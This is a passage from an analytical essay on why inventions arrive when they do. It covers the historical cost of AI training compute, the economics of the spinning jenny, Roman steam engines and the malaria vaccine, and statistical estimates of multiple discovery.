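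The estimate of 16 million cards is optimistic. Epoch AI marks several of the card's specifications as guesses, including the delays in its network connections. The real AlexNet run reached only about 31 percent of its hardware's peak speed. It took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOPs over five to six days on two cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOPs a second. If the larger system did no better, the job would need about 26 million cards, at a cost of nearly $8 billion.

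On the other hand, the run is larger than it had to be. Epoch AI describes 10^26 FLOPs as enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but its own estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25. A job of that size would have needed about 3.5 million of the 2012 cards, costing about $1.1 billion. Epoch AI puts the cards OpenAI used at about $400 million, so for the same job the 2012 hardware would have cost closer to three times as much. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* puts the difference at about tenfold, which roughly matches $5 billion against $400 million, but those sums are for jobs of different sizes. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is uncertain because it rests on secondhand reports. Epoch AI gives it as an example of its speculative category, with a margin of 31 times either way.

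The $5 billion leaves out three costs, one of which is the computers to hold the cards. At eight cards each, 16.8 million cards need 2.1 million computers. If each computer cost $2,000, they would add over $4 billion, not including network cables.

Another is power. NVIDIA rated the GTX 580 at 244 watts, so the cards alone would draw 4.1 gigawatts. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and the rest of each server brings the total to almost 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Three months of electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $1.2 billion. The smaller run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs would need 1.9 gigawatts and about $250 million of electricity. The server allowance is based on a machine built around H100s, so the totals could differ somewhat for older equipment.

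Supply would also have been a limit. NVIDIA's total revenue in the financial year ending in January 2012 was about $4 billion. Nobody could have bought $5 billion of a single GPU model that year unless NVIDIA and its suppliers had expanded production enormously, and buyers on that scale would not have paid $300 each. An order for $1.1 billion would have been about a quarter of NVIDIA's annual sales, which would have been difficult to fill, but a determined government might have managed it over two or three years.

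### From ENIAC to rented chips

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, by Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson, extends the calculation back to the first electronic computers. They estimate what it would have cost to train a model using 10^26 FLOPs at three dates. Shannon founded information theory and in 1948 described how to predict English text from the letters and words before it. Claude Opus is a version of Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic.

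| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | Rented H100s, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $487,000 | $97 million | $1.50 per chip-hour |
| Lifetime | 9 years | 7 years | not needed |
| Power | 150 kW at $0.02 per kWh | 8,200 kW at $0.06 per kWh | included in rent |
| Peak FLOPs per second | 500 | 2.7 × 10^16 | 9.9 × 10^14 per chip |
| Utilization | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Cost of 10^26 FLOPs in 2026 dollars | about $9 × 10^21 | about $12 billion | about $105 million |

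ENIAC, at 500 FLOPs a second for nine years, would complete 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs. Its price plus nine years of electricity comes to about $724,000, or five millionths of a dollar per FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOPs would cost $8.6 × 10^21 after multiplying by 16.93 for inflation. MIT FutureTech rounds this to $9 × 10^21, about 70 million times the world's present yearly output. The run would take about 700 trillion ENIACs, each running for nine years. This count leaves out memory, and ENIAC's electronic memory held only twenty ten-digit numbers.

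Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, would complete 1.5 × 10^24 useful FLOPs in its life, and seven years of electricity would add $30 million to its price. A training run of about 10^26 FLOPs would use up 67 Titans, which would cost $8.5 billion in 2012 dollars, or about $12 billion after inflation. A rented H100, one of today's chips, delivers 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs an hour, so the same run would take 70 million chip-hours.

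These three totals follow from the inputs, but one comparison between them is wrong by a factor of a thousand. MIT FutureTech says the cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan. Dividing $8.6 × 10^21 by $12 billion gives about 719 billion. The 114-fold fall from Titan to rented H100s is correct.

Brown and Fogelson conclude that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012, and they infer that efficiency was what held AI back. Correcting the mistake reduces that ratio to about 1.7, which removes nearly all of the contrast they rely on.

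Their conclusion may still hold, but for a different reason. They assume that investment in notable models grew 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold a year afterwards. Those rates almost exactly match the growth Sevilla and colleagues found in the FLOPs used for training runs, which doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months after it. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the growth in FLOPs, so it is not the same as growth in spending. If the rates do describe FLOPs, training runs grew about 400 billion-fold from 1946 to 2012 while a FLOP became about 700 billion times cheaper, so researchers could have paid for all of that growth without spending more per run. After 2012, runs grew several hundred million-fold while FLOPs became only 114 times cheaper, so most of the remaining growth had to come from bigger budgets.

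Several of the inputs are guesses. MIT FutureTech gives no source for 10^26, and no published count exists for a current Claude model. When developers don't publish these figures, Epoch AI looks for scores on standard tests that match those of models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOPs, which can suggest a model's scale but not its exact size. It lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26. If a current Claude took that much, every cost in the table would be five times higher, about $60 billion in 2012 and over $500 million now, but the ratios between the dates would not change. The 25 percent utilization for Titan came from asking two AI models what was reasonable.

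The 114-fold fall in cost since 2012 is also based on speeds for different number formats. Titan's 2.7 × 10^16 operations per second is its speed with 64-bit numbers, while the H100's figure is for 16-bit numbers. Titan's graphics chips were about three times as fast with 32-bit numbers, which would have been precise enough. At that speed, the 2012 cost would be nearer $4 billion and the fall nearer 40-fold.

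The $4 billion would pay only for time on machines that someone else would have had to build. To finish in three months, as Epoch AI's cards would, a developer would have needed about 1,900 Titans. At $97 million each, they would have cost $182 billion, 36 times as much as Epoch AI's 16 million graphics cards. The Titan estimate assumes about half the utilization that Epoch AI does, which accounts for a factor of two. The rest of the gap arises because a dollar bought 19 times as much peak speed in gaming cards as in Titan. That is partly because the cards' speed is for 32-bit numbers, and partly because Titan's price includes its processors, network and cabinets as well as its graphics chips. Estimates of what something would have cost in 2012 can therefore vary by a factor of ten or more, depending on the hardware assumed.

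### The earliest affordable year

These calculations put the price per FLOP, in 2026 dollars, at about 9 × 10^-5 for ENIAC in 1946, 2.4 × 10^-14 for BlueGene/L in 2005, 1.2 × 10^-16 for Titan in 2012 and 10^-18 for rented chips in 2026. Assuming the price fell by a steady percentage each year between those dates, we can estimate when the machine time for a given model first cost less than a given budget. The FLOP counts are from Epoch AI, except for GPT-2, which uses Dynomight's 10^21, and the last row, which uses MIT FutureTech's assumption.

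| Capability level | FLOPs | Under $100 million from | Under $1 million from | Actually arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs (AlexNet) | 4.7 × 10^17 | about 1981 | about 1993 | 2012 |
| Writing a coherent page (GPT-2) | 10^21 | 2005 or slightly earlier | about 2009 | 2019 |
| Picking up a new task from a few examples (GPT-3) | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 2011 | about 2023 | 2020 |
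| Passing professional exams (GPT-4) | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 2022 | after 2026 | 2023 |
| A current leading model, if it takes 10^26 | 10^26 | 2026 | after 2026 | 2026 |

The table's years before 2005 could be wrong by a decade, because they are based on no prices between ENIAC's and BlueGene/L's. The later years could be wrong by several years, mostly because of utilization and the choice of machine. The table uses the number of FLOPs that developers originally used, but better methods would now reach the same levels with fewer. It includes only machine time, not salaries, failed experiments or the cost of collecting text.

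With a budget of $100 million, AlexNet was affordable about three decades before it was trained, GPT-2 fourteen years before, GPT-3 nine and GPT-4 one. With $1 million, GPT-2 was affordable ten years before it was trained, but GPT-3 was not yet affordable when it was trained, because OpenAI spent more than that. On these prices, whether "modern AI" could have come decades earlier depends on whether the term means AlexNet or GPT-4.

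## Whether anyone would have paid

The falling price of computation shows when somebody could have paid for a capability, but not whether anybody had a reason to. To find that out, we ask whether the invention, at the prices of the time, would have repaid its development to whoever could fund it. It would have if

p × V × s > C

C is the cost of development, and V is the value of the invention to all its users. The funder can collect only a share s of that value, and p is the chance of success as the funder could judge it in advance. Suppose a machine costs £500 to develop and would save its users £5,000. An investor who can collect a fifth of the savings should pay for it if the chance of success is better than even. The value need not be money, since governments also pay for prestige or to protect their troops.

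If the invention's value, V, was too small, it was not worth making and there is no delay to explain. If V was large but nobody could estimate the probability of success, p, refusing to fund it was reasonable and looks like a mistake only in hindsight. If V was large but the share private investors could capture, s, was tiny, they were right to refuse, but a government or charity could have brought the invention forward.

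### The spinning jenny in three countries

A spinning wheel made one thread at a time. The spinning jenny, which the Lancashire weaver James Hargreaves developed in the 1760s, turned a row of spindles from a single wheel and drew out all the threads with a sliding bar. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that the jenny needed no science and little inspiration, so he sets out to explain why anyone took the trouble to make it work. He concludes that it was profitable in Britain but would have lost money in France and India.

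Allen treats the jenny as an investment by a woman who spins at home. It lets her make the same yarn in fewer days. The return on the investment is the interest rate r at which the savings over the machine's life just cover its price:

J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, for t = 1 to n

J is the price of the jenny, w the spinner's daily wage, m the yearly cost of maintenance and n the machine's life in years. ΔL is the number of working days saved each year:

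ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

Y is the number of days a year she spins, D is the fraction of each of those days she spends spinning, and P is how many times more yarn she makes per hour with the jenny.

In Allen's most likely case, a spinner works 40 percent of the day on 250 days a year, the equivalent of 100 full days. The jenny triples her output, so it saves her 67 full days a year. At the English wage of 6.25 pence a day, that saving is worth 417 pence. Subtracting 84 pence for maintenance leaves 333 pence a year on a machine that cost 840, an annual return of 38 percent over ten years. In France, where the wage was 9 sous a day, the same saving is worth 600 sous. Maintenance takes 280, which leaves 320 sous a year on a machine that cost 2,800, an annual return of 2.5 percent. A jenny cost about 134 days' full-time pay in England and about 311 in France.

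| | Allen's most likely case | Allen's range | Most likely case if the spinner keeps her hours and sells more yarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 38% | 12% to 59% | 139% |
| France | 2.5% | −22% to 15% | 54% |
| India | −5.2% | at most 7.3% | not calculated |

Other investments of the time returned about 15 percent, so by Allen's figures buying a jenny made sense in England and almost never in France. Spinners seem to have behaved accordingly. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support. French spinners knew about the jenny. John Holker, an English exile who worked as a French inspector of manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire for one in 1771, and the government promoted copies of it. Ignorance may have been a factor in India, where there is no record of anyone considering the machine.

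Allen thinks the jenny cost at most £500 to develop. At 15 percent interest, ten years of savings from one English jenny were worth about £3.50 more than its price, so about 145 jennies would have covered that cost. In France each jenny lost money at that rate, so building more of them could not have covered it. Hargreaves collected very little of the value. Mobs destroyed his machines, and his lawyer advised him that his patent would fail in court because he had sold jennies before obtaining it. Development was still cheap enough to go ahead, with support from a local merchant, Robert Peel.

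### Objections to the calculation

Allen's formula assumes that the spinner makes no more yarn than before. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, point out that she would then buy an expensive machine and use it only 33 full days a year. They assume instead that she keeps working 100 days and sells three times as much yarn. On that assumption, shown in the last column of the table, the jenny pays easily in France too. They conclude that relative prices do not explain why France failed to adopt it.

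Allen answered in *The Spinning Jenny: A Fresh Look* (2011) that profitability would rise in both countries on this assumption but stay much higher in England. That is true, but a return of 54 percent should still have attracted French buyers. The disagreement depends on whether French spinners could have sold the extra yarn. By the critics' own formula, the French return stays above 15 percent unless the pay for spinning a pound of yarn falls by more than half. In England, that pay could fall by 80 percent before the return dropped so low. Gragnolati and colleagues argue along these lines in a later paper, *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*. They say that labour-saving machines were profitable only where sales grew enough to cover their price, and that for some time England was the only such country. On this account, the obstacle in France was still economic, but it included the size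 of the market as well as the level of wages.

The English wage is also disputed. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, collected records of what women and children earned by hand spinning and found no "high wage economy" there. If the full-time wage was half of what Allen assumed, the English return in his calculation drops from 38 percent to about 8 percent, and the jenny no longer pays.

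Replying to an earlier version of Humphries and Schneider's article, Allen (2018) argued in *Spinning their Wheels* that their records don't show how many hours the women worked. Many of the records come from spinning schools and poor relief, which selected people who spun badly or could not support themselves. Workers in those schemes made 1 to 3 pounds of yarn a week, compared with more than 10 in the one commercial business in the sample. He would also expect low earnings from women who spun for 40 percent of the day. Humphries and Schneider answered in *Wages at the wheel* that an expanded set of records confirms their result, and that spinners earned little even compared with other women. They also object that nobody knows how many spinners matched the "sturdy" and "hardworking" woman whose wage Allen uses.

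Allen is right that a daily wage means little without the hours worked, but this also weakens his own full-time wage, which rests on a few contemporary remarks. I think the French experience is better evidence than either side's wage data. The French government offered a working machine to spinners who knew about it, and they declined. Something about French conditions made it unattractive, whether wages, sales or both.

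Allen's argument explains where the jenny was invented better than when. By his index, the English wage relative to the cost of capital roughly doubled between 1600 and the eighteenth century, and he later found that spinning machinery became much more profitable in the late 1600s. A jenny would therefore have been worth having from about 1700, some sixty years before Hargreaves. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul tried and failed to spin with rollers in the 1740s after spending a reported £50,000 to £60,000, so money was available by then, but they lacked a working method.

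### Steam engines in Rome

The lack of demand is easier to see for Roman steam power. Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, asks what work the earliest useful steam engine, Thomas Newcomen's of 1712, could have done at a profit. It burned so much fuel that in most places men or animals did the same work more cheaply. It paid at the mouth of a deep coal mine, which needed constant pumping and where fuel was almost free. At an iron or gold mine, the owner would have had to haul the fuel in, and an engine burning local wood would soon have used up the nearby trees.

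Deep coal mines exist only where people burn a lot of coal. England had cleared most of its forests, so from the sixteenth century households switched to coal for cooking and heating. Miners exhausted the seams near the surface and by the late 1600s were digging below the water table. The engines that pumped out the water then improved for decades until they were efficient enough to run away from the mines, where cotton spinning created a use for them.

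The Romans burned mainly wood and charcoal. They spun thread on hand-held drop spindles, and their looms were about a tenth as productive as the flying-shuttle looms of the eighteenth century, so weavers could not have used much more thread. They also could not easily have made a steam engine's cylinder. European gunfounders had spent three centuries learning to make strong metal tubes for cannon, and the Romans had no use for such tubes. Devereaux concludes that Romans given Newcomen's plans would have needed either new technology or all-bronze parts to build the engine, and would then have had no profitable use for it.

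Two online replies object to his wider conclusion. *Why didn't the Roman Empire have an industrial revolution?* argues that he allows for other routes to industry but gives them no weight. *Romae Industriae*, which looks for Rome's binding constraint, notes that his strategy is to read everything into one case, Britain. These are good objections to the claim that Rome could not have industrialised in any way. They are much weaker objections to the claim that Newcomen's engine would have lost money there, because that claim depends only on Roman fuel, mines and metalworking.

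Some historians would put knowledge before demand. In *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, Mokyr (2002) argues that technologies stop improving when people don't understand why they work. He applies this to pumps and textile machinery, which before 1750 improved for a while and then reached a plateau. On this view, the Romans might have built a crude engine for a coal mine, but nobody would have improved it for long. Britain had both the mines and the growing knowledge, so we can't tell from its history which mattered more.

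Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger (2022), in *Why Britain?*, call the debate over Britain's lead "largely unsettled". Their patent data suggest that British inventors worked more than French ones on technologies that helped advance other technologies, such as steam engines and machine tools. They allow that high wages and cheap coal may have steered British inventors toward these technologies, in which case prices also affected which ideas people had.

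### A payoff nobody could estimate

Suppose a project costs $300 million and would be worth $10 billion to its funder if it succeeded. It is worth funding if its chance of success is above 3 percent. The expected payoff is $500 million at a 5 percent chance and $100 million at a 1 percent chance, but very few people can tell those chances apart in a field where nobody has tried anything similar.

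Delay makes the project harder to justify. If the $10 billion arrives only after twenty years and the funder could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, it is worth about $1.5 billion today. The project then needs a 20 percent chance of success to be worth funding.

Dynomight illustrates the problem with a story about the Romans, who never explored the Atlantic because they saw nothing to gain from it. If they had found a chest of gold in Carthage labelled as coming from an island in the ocean, they would plausibly have learned to build the ships to get there. The chest would have raised their estimates of p and V without making shipbuilding any cheaper.

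The United States was in a similar position with the moon landing. It knew the physics and wanted to get there, so engineers could divide the project into parts and work on each. Much was still uncertain when President Kennedy proposed the landing in 1961, since the country had put only one man into space, for fifteen minutes. But the uncertainty was about whether engineers could do a job they understood, on time and within budget.

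In 2000, a funder could not have estimated p, V or C for language models. Dynomight thinks this uncertainty began to fall around 2018 with scaling laws, which are measured rules for how much a model improves with more computation, and investment then grew quickly.

A funder in 2005 might not have paid for GPT-2 even with perfect knowledge of it. It wrote a sensible page only about half the time, and only on familiar topics, so it would have been hard to sell. GPT-2 was valuable mostly as evidence that larger models would be better, and the machine time for GPT-3 would have cost more than $100 million until about 2011. The funder would have had to wait years for hardware that could build on the result.

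Even if a funder was right to refuse $300 million for a full project, a small trial may still have been worth funding. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an approach is sound, and a sound approach has a one in ten chance of success. The overall chance of success is 1 percent, so the full project is a bad bet. But if a $5 million trial can show whether the approach is sound, the funder can stop there nine times out of ten. In the tenth case, the project has an expected profit of $700 million. The plan as a whole therefore has an expected profit of $70 million minus the cost of the trial, or $65 million. A historian should therefore ask whether anybody refused to pay for small experiments.

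### A vaccine whose makers could not profit

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. *Why we didn’t get a malaria vaccine sooner* (Works in Progress, 2023) puts the annual loss at about 46 million years of healthy life. If each of those years is valued at only $100, a vaccine that prevented a quarter of the loss would be worth over $1 billion a year. Between 2007 and the article's publication, donors and industry spent about $160 million a year on developing a malaria vaccine.

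The drug company GSK and its partners had a promising vaccine, called RTS,S, by 1997, when it protected six of seven volunteers deliberately exposed to malaria, and a trial among men in the Gambia followed in 1998. The American army had paid for much of the early research to protect its troops, but no longer thought the vaccine worth funding. GSK agreed to go on only if the researchers found outside money, since the buyers would be poor countries and the company had committed to sell without profit. The money came from the Malaria Vaccine Initiative, which had a grant from the Gates Foundation. By 2015 the trials had cost over $550 million, compared with $100 million to $200 million for recent vaccines against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in children.

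A company in GSK's position has another reason to hold back. Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, supplies 90 percent of the vaccines used in Africa. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, a buyer that large can insist on a price that covers little more than production. A company that foresees this will not invest, which economists call the hold-up problem. Rivals can also copy a successful vaccine. The second malaria vaccine, R21, uses the same parasite protein as RTS,S, and its developers already knew that the protein could work.

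Lack of money explains only part of the wait. Charles Laveran found the malaria parasite in 1880, but it changes form several times inside the body, and researchers had no rodent in which to study it until 1948. They could not reproduce its whole life cycle in the laboratory until 1964, when two scientists noticed in the original papers that the infected rats lived in forests at about 20°C. Other laboratories had kept their mosquitoes about ten degrees too warm. Reading those papers more closely might have saved some of those sixteen years without extra funding.

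A lack of money could have been what held a malaria vaccine back only from about 1998, when there was a candidate worth testing. That candidate, RTS,S, then spent 23 years in trials and pilot studies before the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended it for wide use in 2021. Vaccines spend an average of eight years in trials. Some of the extra fifteen years went on testing older children before infants, and some on pilot studies that the WHO required because of a possible link to meningitis, which the pilots did not confirm. The pilots took four years to set up, partly because researchers had to raise more money. Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* also attributes the delay to both the parasite's biology and a lack of urgency and funding.

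One remedy is an advance market commitment, in which donors promise to subsidise purchases of a vaccine that does not yet exist, if it works and poor countries want it. This raises s without a high price for patients. In 2004 the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed a malaria commitment of about $3.2 billion. Nobody adopted it, but in 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation offered $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. Three vaccines qualified, and vaccination rates in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world five years faster than they did for rotavirus. Glennerster co-wrote the Works in Progress article, which argues that a commitment would probably have hastened the malaria vaccine too. However, the pneumococcal vaccines were already in late trials, so their success shows that a commitment can speed up the last stage of development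 but gives little evidence about earlier stages.

### Telling a lack of money from a lack of ideas

Rejected proposals are the most direct evidence that money was missing, because they show that somebody had the idea. The malaria researchers had a vaccine to test but had to search for a sponsor. For GPT-2, the equivalent would be a rejected plan from the 2000s to train a very large neural network on text. If no such plan turns up, the idea may have been missing, but this is weaker evidence because people seldom write proposals they expect funders to reject.

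If a rich sponsor had the same goal and the invention still did not arrive, that is evidence that a lack of money did not hold it back. Wyatt and Paul reportedly spent at least a hundred times what the jenny cost and still had no working machine. Google cared enough about predicting words to compile counts of word sequences in 2006. It could afford larger experiments with neural networks, so if it did not run them, that was more likely because it did not expect them to work.

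Budgets spent on something else are harder to interpret. From 1955 the World Health Organization ran a campaign to eradicate malaria, mostly by spraying the insecticide DDT. The United States provided over 85 percent of the campaign's special fund. The organisers believed that existing tools were enough, so scientists left research to manage the spraying. Governments were willing to pay to end malaria, but they did not think they needed a vaccine. BlueGene/L is less informative because its owners had no interest in language, so their budget shows what a machine cost but not what a language model was worth to anyone.

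Another test is whether people invested once a working example existed. Dynomight observes that each new demonstration of a language model has made other companies invest more, which suggests that they had the money earlier but lacked confidence in the result. French spinners, by contrast, saw a working jenny in the 1770s and still did not buy it.

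## Whether the idea was within reach

People never put many of their ideas into a proposal, so another way to judge whether an idea was within reach is to count how many people had it independently. When several people did, sociologists call it multiple discovery. If five people made an invention within a few years, it would probably have come at about the same time without any one of them. The date of an invention that only one person ever thought of may have depended on luck.

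In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. According to Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for discoveries between 1420 and 1901, and found five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. The sociologist Robert Merton had 261 cases by 1961. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he also observed that scholars had repeatedly arrived at the idea of multiple discovery since the early nineteenth century.

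Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. Their list of discoveries made independently by several people is weak support, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy argues that such lists show only that several people can have the same idea. To learn how often they do, researchers need a list of discoveries chosen without regard to how many people made each one.

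### How often people have the same idea

Potter's list of about 190 major inventions meets that condition. For each one, he looked for other independent inventors. In 72 cases (38 percent), more than one person had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The number rises to 105 (55 percent) if we include serious attempts that failed and workable designs that nobody built. The rate barely varied over time or between types of invention.

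Potter sometimes had to guess whether two inventors had worked independently. Thomas Hancock apparently began work on vulcanising rubber only after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so he doesn't count as an independent inventor. But it is unclear whether Werner von Siemens got the idea of an electric tram from a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's.

Clancy reviews studies of ordinary research and patents, and they give much lower rates than Potter's.

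| Field and period | What the researchers counted | Share found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Academic science, 1966 | projects that a rival finished first | about 2.5% |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | proteins that two or more teams worked on at the same time | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | new technical terms that more than one paper introduced in the same year | 5.6% |
| Medicine and biology | pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together | under 0.04% |
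| American patents, 1998–2014 | official disputes over who invented something first | 0.02% |

The structural biology figure is probably the best. Researchers in that field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and send each result to a shared database, which typically keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein, who did the study, could therefore see when several teams had been working on closely related proteins. The 1966 figure comes from the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 percent of whom said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy roughly doubles that, assuming the average project was half finished. He thinks 5.6 percent is too high for evolutionary medicine, because one author may have used the same new term in two papers.

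The two lowest figures miss many repeats. Michaël Bikard's citation-based method detects a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of several papers citing them is available. It also relies on scientists being willing to credit several teams with one discovery, and Bikard points out in INSEAD Knowledge that technological inventions don't work this way. The patent figure counts only disputes that reached a decision, so it leaves out anyone who saw a rival's patent and gave up.

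Another estimate from patents allows more time for reinvention. Within about a decade, examiners had used about 14 percent of a large sample of American patents to reject a later application as not new. Many of those applicants only had to narrow their claims, so Clancy estimates that at most 8 percent of the patents were reinvented. Some of the apparent reinventors may also have copied the original.

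Potter's rate of repeats is 13 times Hill and Stein's rate for proteins, partly because important problems attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Potter also allows more time between repeats. He counts Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a device like the transistor and the transistor Bell Labs built some two decades later as a repeat, while Hill and Stein count only overlapping work.

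These rates can replace the made-up yearly chances in the ether example. If somebody drops an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 percent a year, Clancy puts the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years at 54 to 67 percent. At 10 percent a year, the rate he suggests for important ideas, that chance is 12 percent.

Potter thinks the ideas most at risk of being overlooked are those whose importance isn't obvious beforehand, since few people work on them. His list includes some inventions of this type, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of repeats. But he calls this weak evidence because he did not calculate separate rates for inventions that people valued at the time and those they valued only later.

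### Estimating how many ideas people missed

The share of repeats also gives a rough estimate of how many ideas nobody had. Suppose people find available ideas at random, and each idea has μ independent discoverers on average. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many people each have a small chance of success. The chance that exactly k people find a given idea is

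P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

If μ is 1, nobody finds 37 percent of the ideas, one person finds another 37 percent, and two or more people find the remaining 26 percent. A historian can see only the 63 percent that somebody found, and 42 percent of those are repeats. For any μ,

share of found ideas with several discoverers = 1 − μ / (e^μ − 1)

We can therefore calculate μ from an observed share, and then use μ to calculate the share of ideas that nobody found, which is e^(−μ).

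| | Share with several discoverers | μ | Share nobody found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 2.9% | 0.06 | 94% |
| Major inventions, successes and near-successes | 38% | 0.89 | 41% |
| Major inventions, with failed attempts and unbuilt designs | 55% | 1.44 | 24% |

The last column covers only the period in which a second discovery would still have counted as independent. For proteins, this is roughly the time a team takes to finish and publish. Most proteins that nobody worked out in one such period could still be worked out in the next.

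Some evidence suggests that discoverers do arrive at random. According to *What Technology Wants*, the psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, for a total of 1,546 cases, and found that the numbers of discoveries with two, three, four and more discoverers fit a Poisson distribution.

Lists like these contain no single discoveries, but they can still give an estimate of μ, because the ratio of triples to doubles should equal μ/3. If μ is 1, there should be three doubles for every triple. However, a collector is more likely to hear of a discovery with five claimants than of one with two, which makes the estimate of μ too high and the estimated share of missed ideas too low.

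The formula also assumes that all ideas are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 available ideas. Fifty are obvious and average three discoverers each, while the other fifty are obscure and average 0.1. People will find about 52 of the 100, nearly all of them obvious, and about 40 of the 52 will have more than one discoverer. Applied to those figures, the formula gives 9 percent as the share of ideas that people missed, when they actually missed 48 percent.

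Another error makes the share of missed ideas look too high. Merton said that "all singleton discoveries are imminent multiples", because researchers drop a project when somebody else publishes the result. In 1949 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard described giving up some questions after he saw other authors taking the same approach. If many people do this, the true μ is higher than the estimate from recorded repeats.

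### When people tried, and what stopped them

The formula can't show whether people missed a particular idea, so for a single invention, the record of who tried to make it and when is more useful. Suppose an invention has been possible for a century and two people make it independently, each at a random time in that century. The chance that they do so within a year of each other is about 2 percent. When two people make an invention at almost the same time, something they both needed had probably just become available, and the invention was not very late.

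Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes that many American patent disputes involve near-simultaneous inventions. In one study of such disputes, both sides could prove in 70 percent of cases that they had a working model within a year of each other. But disputes overrepresent near-simultaneous inventions, because inventors who arrive decades apart seldom end up in a dispute over who was first.

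If many people try over a long period and fail, the idea was available but something else was missing. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, and *What Technology Wants* cites a count of 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built his transistor with the materials of the 1920s. Several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a neural network's weights.

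People may also have an idea without seeing its use. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently found the four-factor formula, which helps engineers calculate how much material a nuclear chain reaction needs. Secrecy kept the teams apart. The physicist Spencer Weart found that only two of them used the formula in their experiments, while the other four treated it as mere theory.

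### Knowledge the discoverers shared

*What Technology Wants* concludes that the formula was inevitable at the time. But all six teams had studied the same pre-war physics, so by Mokyr's reasoning their agreement shows only that the formula was likely given that physics. Mokyr accepts that someone else would have invented the light bulb if Edison had never lived, but he thinks we should ask instead whether other cultures would eventually have invented it if the Western world had never discovered electricity. His answer is basically no.

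Some knowledge depends on an instrument. Mokyr says we can be practically sure that no one would have thought of the germ theory of disease without microscopes. Around 1830 the amateur optician Joseph Jackson Lister used theory to design combinations of lenses that reduced average image distortion from 19 to 3 percent. Better microscopes helped make the work of Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch possible. Between 1880 and 1900, bacteriologists using Koch's methods discovered a new disease-causing germ about every two years.

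Mokyr's claim is slightly too strong for the general idea of germs. People already knew that some patients infected others through close contact, and they could guess without a lens that something invisible was responsible. But showing that a particular organism causes tuberculosis requires seeing it. If Lister's lenses were the last prerequisite for that, the delay was about fifty years, and part of it may have been spent waiting for Koch's experimental methods.

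People could also use a technique without knowing why it worked. Nicolas Appert developed canning in 1795, before anyone knew that bacteria spoil food. He heated the food more than necessary, which made it unappetising. Making good canned food required germ theory, and canned food remained unpopular until after Pasteur's discoveries.

Mokyr also asks whether the germ theory was inevitable once people had microscopes. If Columbus had not sailed west, somebody else would eventually have found America because it was there to find, but Mokyr isn't sure that the same is true of scientific theories. He sees the success of techniques based on chemistry and physics as a reason to think these sciences describe something real, though he notes that a false theory can also lead to a working technique.

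### Communities that lost touch

If shared knowledge explains why people have the same ideas, groups with less contact should have fewer ideas in common. The First World War provides a test. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent after the war began. Judged by their titles, American papers before 1914 were about as similar to the closest German papers as to the closest American ones, but they became less similar to the German papers each year until the war ended. Scientists on the two sides seem to have moved to different subjects, though some of the change may reflect what each country needed for the war.

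The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. In 1990 he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Both groups had the same early literature and needed little equipment, so this is fairly good evidence that a large, well-trained community can miss an idea for decades. But it is one anecdote. Clancy suggests checking how many of the hundred most-cited Soviet results that never reached the West had a Western counterpart, which would show how common such gaps were.

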